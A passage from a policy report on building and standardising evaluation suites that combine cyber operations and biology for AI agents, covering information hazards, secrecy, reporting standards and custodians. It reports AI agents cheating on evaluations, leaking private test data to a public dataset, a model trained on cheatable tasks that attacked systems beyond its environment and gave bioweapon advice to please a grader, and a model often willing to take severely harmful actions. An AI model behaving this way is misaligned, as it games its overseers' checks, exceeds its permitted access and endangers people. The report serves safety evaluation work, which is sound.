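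Some precautions concern the wording of the task. Anthropic wants prompts to give instructions, such as "do not access the internet", instead of claims that may be false, such as "you have no internet access". It also found that one fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Testers may give an invented company a plausible name to see whether an agent behaves differently when a test looks real, but they should first check that nobody uses the name.

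Impossible tasks are a particular problem for a combined suite. The evaluation in the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Anthropic and AISI now want testers to confirm that each task has a solution within its scope.

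A combined test needs some runs that the agent can't solve because testers have withheld the growth table or the layout key. An agent under pressure to find an answer might then look for it in places it shouldn't. Testers can reduce this risk by accepting "there is not enough information" as a complete answer, and by saying so in every version of the task. They could also do these runs without network access, since the agent has nothing to retrieve.

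For the few runs that need a physical laboratory, a person should relay the agent's instructions to the machines. In ABC-Bench's laboratory trial, a person loaded each program onto the robot, and a combined test could add a biologist's check before that step. Anthropic has started to preview a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, with a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers. The specification may eventually make it safer for agents to control equipment directly, but a test that deliberately encourages an agent to bypass security would be a poor place to try it first.

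This isolation will make some agents look less capable than they would be in real use, where an attacker can search the internet. AISI allowed internet access for that reason. CSIS accepts this drawback. Musheno argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories or classified networks, that they should not do so after the recent failures, and that testers should disclose the resulting limitations.

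### Why the whole may reveal more than its parts

Test designers can check each task for dangerous information before they publish it, but for a combined suite they also have to consider what the tasks reveal together. True statements that are each harmless can create an information hazard if a reader didn't already know which ones to combine or in what order.

Suppose a suite has six stages, each needing only a skill described in ordinary textbooks. The stages could go in 720 orders. Most would be obviously unworkable, but a reader wouldn't have to search for a good one because the suite would include an order chosen by experts. Ackerman and colleagues restrict access to their list of tasks for a similar reason.

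The threat model would reveal even more than the order of stages, including which pathways the experts considered plausible, what kind of actor could attempt each one, and which obstacle would probably stop that actor. A combined suite carries an extra risk because few people know both fields well. Someone trained in biology may never have considered how computer access could help, and a document that made the connection would spare them some of the reasoning.

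Test results can be hazardous too. A table of success rates by stage would help testers see where an agent fails, but it would also show an attacker which stages to leave to the agent and which need a person.

Nobody has measured how much any of this would help an attacker. An actor with a well-ordered plan would still need the skills, materials and opportunity to carry it out, and some capable groups could probably work out the order of the steps themselves. The benefit would be greatest for someone, perhaps an insider, who already had most of the resources but hadn't thought of the pathway.

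### Restricting what people can see

Testers have several ways to protect a suite's contents, and each one makes it harder for outsiders to check the work.

| Remedy | What it hides | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold some prompts | The exact wording of sensitive tasks | Whether the wording gave hints or provoked refusals |
| Use harmless stand-ins | The dangerous version of each task | Whether the stand-in needs the same skill, if the threat model is secret |
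| Keep the whole task set private | All the tasks and answers | Whether the tasks are sound and the scoring is right |
| Give access only to vetted people | The tasks, from everyone else | Anything the vetted reviewers don't report |
| Publish only totals | Success at each stage | Why the total changed, or which field limited it |

Withholding a prompt is the least disruptive way to protect a test's contents. Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for ABC-Bench's screening task, and large AI companies still use the benchmark and mention its tasks in the documents that accompany their models. But without the prompt, a reader can't judge whether different wording would have produced fewer refusals. The task's description also reveals what the testers considered worth measuring, even if the prompt stays secret.

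Anyone can rerun a test that uses harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. But publishing an explanation of which dangerous task each stand-in represents, and why, may reveal the pathway that the stand-ins were meant to hide. Without that explanation, outsiders can check that an agent scored 40% on the fluorescent protein test, but they can't tell what the score implies about risk.

A private task set protects more, and also makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a US government testbed, launched in July 2026, that evaluates models on non-public data. If a combined suite were private, readers would have to trust the institution that ran it, and errors could go unnoticed for longer. METR attributes many of the agents' attempts to cheat in the OpenAI incident to tasks that the benchmark's designers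 hadn't realised were impossible, and outsiders can't find such mistakes in tasks they never see.

Private tasks are also only as safe as the computers that hold them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers systematically probed its public systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered the incident a near miss. An evaluator with a detailed threat model combining cyber operations and biology would be a more attractive target than most.

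The agent being tested can also leak the test's contents. During the Hugging Face incident, agents that were not properly contained copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The machines an agent uses should therefore never hold the threat model, the answers or any task other than the current one.

Giving vetted reviewers access is one way to check private work, and METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how this might be done. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR stated at the top of the report whether the removals had affected its conclusions, so readers know whether anything important is missing. Reviewers of a combined suite could publish the same kind of statement about its threat model and tasks.

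The arrangement wasn't fully independent. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and METR acknowledged considering how its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The three investigators also had too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A suite with a few dozen tasks would be much easier to review, provided the testers could find reviewers who understood both cyber operations and biology and qualified for access.

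Publishing only totals is the least attractive of these remedies because it hides where an agent fails. Testers could instead report how many runs reached each stage, with the stages numbered rather than named. Readers might guess some of the names, especially in a short test, but they would learn much less than from a labelled table.

### Whether to write such a suite

Not writing a dangerous test is the surest way to keep it from leaking. A combined suite would quickly lose its value as a test, but its threat model could stay useful to an attacker for years. If the suite went out of date as quickly as AISI's Zero Energy range, it would produce useful scores for only a year or so.

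Someone could also use the suite to train a model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for succeeding at tasks, requires tasks, tools and a program that scores the results. A well-built test suite has all three, so anyone who obtained it could train an agent to complete the pathway. The automatic scoring that makes the suite a good test would also make this training easier. Harmless stand-ins reduce the danger but don't remove it, because an agent that learns to recognise and use files from a network could apply the skill elsewhere. A developer might also train a model on the suite by accident, which would make that model's scores on it meaningless.

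A model trained on badly designed tasks could learn harmful behavior, which would be worse than learning the skills being tested. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulated tests afterwards, the model attacked systems outside its assigned environment and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic chose those tasks for their flaws, so the experiment doesn't show what well-designed tasks would teach. But flaws are common. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training tasks in a review in the spring, and a first set of tasks combining cyber operations and biology would probably have at least as high a rate of flaws.

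On the other hand, not testing for a capability doesn't remove it from the model. Without a test, developers might discover a dangerous combination of skills only after release, when an attacker uses it. Secrecy also hinders defenders, who can't strengthen the weakest point of a pathway that nobody has studied.

Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. Its pre-release tests did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did, because none had combined mixed signals about whether the exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The comparison with a cyber and biological suite is loose, though, because this test measured what a model was willing to do, and both of the conditions it combined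 were within cybersecurity.

The two sides are partly arguing about different suites. A test like the layout key example contains no account of a real attack, so publishing it would carry little risk, and it could show whether agents can use what they retrieve. The objections are much stronger against a realistic suite built from a detailed threat model. Only an institution that can protect classified work should attempt one, and only after it has privately found a plausible pathway that needs both cyber and biology skills. Musheno recommends that Congress fund secure cyber ranges and controlled biological facilities, where such an institution could run the tests.

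Even the private study would create the most sensitive document in the project. The forum proposal would assign this study to a student on a short mentoring programme. That could be safe if the student covered only broad categories and someone with security experience reviewed the work before anyone shared it. A ranked list of specific pathways, with the capabilities each one requires, would need much better protection than such a programme is likely to have.

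## What would make a suite a common standard

If one institution built a combined suite and kept it to itself, its scores would mean little to anyone who couldn't compare them with other results. For their results to be comparable, testers would have to agree to run the same tasks, follow the same procedure with tasks of their own, or publish the same facts about each test. People call all three a "standard", but they differ in how much they reveal and how good a comparison they allow.

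### Common tasks, procedures and reports

Common tasks allow the most direct comparison because every tester gives agents the same items and scores them the same way. If the tasks must stay private, either one institution has to run every test or a few approved institutions have to hold copies, and each copy makes a leak more likely.

With a common procedure, testers build their own tasks to a shared specification and run them under agreed conditions. For the layout key test, the specification might set the number of machines, the size of the table and the token budget, and require one outdated draft, while each tester invents the network. Testers don't have to share their tasks. But one tester's network may be harder to search than another's, so equal scores don't necessarily mean equal ability.

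With a common report, testers can use different tasks and methods as long as they disclose the same facts about them. This works even when the tasks are secret, because most of the facts concern the conditions of the test. But a common report gives the weakest comparison because, as NTI points out, reporting can show that two testers used different systems or procedures, but not that their methods measure the same thing.

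A combined suite could use different kinds of standard for different tests. Harmless tests like the layout key test could become common tasks, since publishing them carries little risk. For realistic tests, a common report is feasible now, but a common procedure would be harder because a specification written from a detailed threat model would reveal much of that model.

For a suite to be a common standard, developers must run its tests in the same format. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included the Virology Capabilities Test in a format where the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, an improvement the easier format had hidden. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe this case in *What do model reports say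 about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and note that SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.

### What already exists

The most detailed common reporting standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford wrote it with one independent researcher, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat model, how the testers built and graded the test, how they tried to get the model's best performance, the results, the baselines and the interpretation. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

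STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could run a badly flawed test and still score well by describing it fully enough for readers to see the flaws. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can share it with an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The same arrangement could work for a private combined suite.

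STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. STREAM suggests that extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly easy. However, adding cyber criteria to the biological ones would not be enough for a combined test, because neither set would cover what passes between the two fields.

Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. The reports predate the standard, so the exercise measured existing habits rather than compliance. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they considered, and none met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers got the model to perform at its best, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while the OpenAI and Anthropic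 reports gave human scores but no confidence intervals. All three researchers also helped write STREAM, although they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. More recent reports may be better. The problem is not limited to biology. *Evaluation Cards* examined results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found systematic gaps in reporting.

The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy of biological evaluations offers a shared vocabulary but imposes no requirements on testers. Experts from the Forum's member companies and from outside sorted evaluations by method (benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies) and by the four biological domains described earlier. Readers can use a label such as "benchmark, automated processes" to see roughly what kind of test produced a score, which helps them avoid comparing unlike things. A combined test would need a second label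 for its cyber stages, which the taxonomy lacks.

Governments have concentrated on procedure. In July 2026, a group of government AI institutes completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance covers how outside evaluators can choose an existing test, set it up, keep full logs and find errors. It builds on a draft for voluntary use from NIST, the American standards agency.

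The guidance isn't limited to one field, so in that respect it suits a combined test better than the others. But it formally excludes testing agents, studying human uplift, building new tests and interpreting results. The International Network says many of the recommended practices also apply to agents, and refers readers elsewhere for matters such as scaffolds and isolation. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will focus particularly on agents in their next round of guidance.

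NTI's working group, whose work plan dates from August 2026, is trying to establish when two biological results are comparable. NTI convenes the group with Concordia AI, and SecureBio gives technical advice. Its members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, which makes it one of the few places where Chinese and Western evaluators compare methods. Membership is by invitation, and NTI doesn't publish the list of members.

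The group plans to produce a taxonomy, a reporting template and an exercise in which members apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards and release. The exercise could be especially useful because it should show whether people disagree about the evidence, the threat model or the level of risk they accept. But the group covers only general-purpose models, biological models and the interactions between them. It will not run or certify tests, and its members may discuss only public information. It could therefore help write a common report but could not hold a private suite.

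None of the four therefore fully covers a combined test of an agent. The most practical starting point would be STREAM's criteria, together with the network's procedural rules and some additions for the handover.

### What two laboratories would have to report

The table lists what two laboratories that each run a combined test would have to state to know whether their results agree.

| Item | What to state | What could mislead readers otherwise |
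|---|---|---|
| Test | Version, tasks used, and which field each stage belongs to | One laboratory may have run an easier version |
| Model | Exact version, who ran it, and whether it is the released one | Companies that host a model may run it with different settings |
| Scaffold and tools | Software, instructions, tools and network access | A better scaffold can look like a better model |
| Safeguards | Which were on, for each field, and any attempt to get around them | A blocked agent can look like an incapable one |
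| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and attempts, and the reasoning setting | An agent that ran out of budget can look incapable |
| Runs | Number of runs of each task, with a confidence interval | A difference may be due to chance |
| Refusals | Number at each stage, and how the score counts them | The same runs can give very different scores |
| Handover | Starting access, and whether the agent used its own result or a supplied one | Supplied material usually raises the score |
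| Baseline | Who the people were, and their tools, time and pay | People and agents may have taken different tests |
| Limits | Stages left out, and results that would have changed the conclusion | Readers may extend the result to a whole pathway |

The laboratories don't have to standardize all of these. The International Network distinguishes between scoring, which should always be the same, and the conditions in which a model produces its answers. Those conditions should be the same if the aim is to compare models under fixed settings, but a tester who wants to measure the most a model can do may have to adapt the prompt and settings to it. For a combined test, each laboratory could publish one result with a shared scaffold and another with the best scaffold it could build. The shared scaffold would make the results comparable, and the other would give a better estimate of what a determined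 actor could achieve.

Testers who adapt the scaffold may fit it to the particular tasks. The International Network recommends setting aside 20 to 30% of the items for the final test and not looking at them while making adjustments. A combined suite might have only 20 linked tasks, which would leave four to six to set aside. Generating new versions of one task doesn't make up for having so few. A scaffold tuned on the layout key test might include a reminder to look for outdated drafts, which would help with every new layout, so success on those layouts would reveal little about other kinds of handover.

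Safeguards are more complicated in a combined test than in tests of one field. A laboratory might have permission to switch off a model's cyber filter but not its biological one. Its agent could then get through the network but stop at the biological analysis, while the same model in another laboratory finished the task. Each laboratory would have to list its safeguards by field, because reporting them as "partly on" would not explain the difference.

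With few runs, two results can also look different when they aren't. If an agent succeeds in 12 of 50 runs at one laboratory and 20 of 50 at the other, the scores are 24% (95% confidence interval 14 to 37%) and 40% (28 to 54%). Chance could easily produce this gap even if every setting was the same.

Those intervals describe repeated runs of one task. They don't cover the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other, similar tasks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On new questions of the same kind, its score would probably fall between 74% and 89%. For a combined suite with only five linked tasks, the range would be much wider, however many times testers run each one.

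Baselines need the same care. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests, which Google's report alone could not have shown. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had, so the comparison on that test was unfair.

Judging by the three reports Reed and colleagues studied, developers are most likely to neglect the last row of the table. For the layout key test, a laboratory could write that a score of 40% is the rate at which this agent, with this scaffold and budget, found and correctly used the key on an undefended practice network. It should add that the test didn't measure whether the agent could avoid a defender, do harder biology or help a person. STREAM also calls for developers to say beforehand what score would change their conclusion, so they can't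 move the threshold after seeing the result.

### Who could hold and run the suite

Developers have the best access to their models. They can test a model before release, without its safeguards, and read its raw reasoning. But a developer that held the suite could accidentally train on it, and would be grading its own product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices at the Forum's member companies, acknowledges that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims and add independence and expertise.

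Independent evaluators can test models from several companies in the same way, and some have deep knowledge of either cyber operations or biology. However, they depend on developers for access to models and usually can't see classified information about threats. They may also find it hard to keep a realistic suite secure, as the probing of METR's systems suggests.

Government institutes are better placed to use classified information, and some already have access to unreleased models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. Those arrangements depend on the companies' continued cooperation.

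NIST is also trying out a way to keep test tasks private that a combined suite could copy. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme in which developers submit models and NIST tests them on unseen data. The tasks never leave the agency, so it can run the same test on every model without publishing it. NIST is starting with a small number of models and tasks, and has cautioned against reading too much into early results. For a combined suite, the agency would also need to run each model inside an isolated network with the model's safeguards off, which would require much more from developers than providing access to an ordinary interface.

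A government institute seems the best custodian for realistic tasks, because designers outside government can't use the best information about threats. Such a suite would be difficult to make international, because governments share classified information with only some allies. The network's ten members could hardly all hold the same tasks, and China isn't a member. Comparisons between countries would probably have to rely on the harmless tasks and a common report.

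Whoever holds the suite would have to bring together people who usually work apart. STREAM notes that a developer's dangerous capability tests are often run by different in-house teams and outside evaluators, under severe time pressure. If a cyber team and a biology team each built half of a combined test, they might both fail to check whether the file that leaves the network makes sense to a biologist. One person or small group should therefore be responsible for the handover between the two halves and agree on the file's format and contents with both teams.

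This division of work could also help with secrecy. The biology team wouldn't need to know how an agent gets into the practice network, and the cyber team wouldn't need to see the biological part of the threat model. Only the people responsible for the handover and a few reviewers would see the complete test. Mistakes would then be more likely to go unnoticed, so those reviewers would need enough time to run the test themselves.

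A common suite would also need rules about who sees the results. The Canadian institute suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. For a combined test, the public could get the overall rate and the test conditions, and trusted bodies could get the results by stage. The developer could get enough detail about failures and safeguards to fix the model, but not the tasks.

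### Replacing tasks without losing the comparison

Any suite will need new tasks as agents improve, but scores on the old and new versions can't be compared directly. If an agent scores 95% on the old version and its successor scores 90% on the new one, the successor may be better, worse or the same. Testers can measure how the versions differ in difficulty by running several agents on both.

| Agent | Version 1 | Version 2 |
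|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 21% |
| B | 80% | 42% |
| C | 95% | 78% |

Version 2 is harder than version 1. Each agent's odds of success (successes per failure) are about 5.5 times lower on version 2. Agent A's odds, for example, fall from 1.5 to about 0.27. If a new agent, D, takes only version 2 and scores 90%, its odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying by 5.5 gives odds of 49.5 to 1, so D would probably have scored about 98% on version 1.

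The example also shows why the suite needed replacing. Testers would need nearly 600 runs of each agent to reliably distinguish C's 95% from D's 98% on version 1, but about 140 to distinguish 78% from 90% on version 2.

This conversion assumes that the new version is harder by the same factor for every agent, as in the simplest forms of item response theory. NIST has tested related statistical models on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that these methods can estimate the difficulty of individual items. A combined suite could easily break the assumption of a uniform factor. If the designers make the network harder to search but leave the biology alone, the score of an agent that is weak at cyber tasks will fall much more than that of one that is weak at biology. Testers should link the versions stage by stage, and start a new series if the factor differs widely between agents,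 because a continued trend would compare two different skills.

The agents that link the versions have to stay the same. Developers withdraw old models, and the International Network warns that a company hosting a model may change how it runs without changing its name. Open-weight models are more dependable because testers can keep their own copies and freeze the scaffold too. But once a reference agent scores close to zero on the newest version, testers can't use it to measure how much harder that version is, and they need a stronger agent. Each new link adds some error, so a comparison across five versions would be much less certain than across one.

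The custodian should also label each version. The International Network recommends three-part version numbers, in which the first part changes with the design, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with error corrections. A correction can change scores as much as a redesign can, for example by making an impossible task possible. Rerunning a reference agent after every change that could affect scores would reveal such differences.

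It would help to decide in advance when to replace a version, perhaps when the best agents score above 90% on a stage. Otherwise, a custodian might keep an easy test because it has a long record, or drop one because it gave an awkward result. AISI took five months to build a single cyber range, so work on the next version would have to begin well before the current one is due for replacement.

Testers could publish the harmless tasks from a retired version so outsiders can check the scoring and look for mistakes. They should withhold some of the current tasks. The Canadian institute recommends comparing a model's scores on public and withheld items, because a much higher score on the public items suggests that the model has trained on them.
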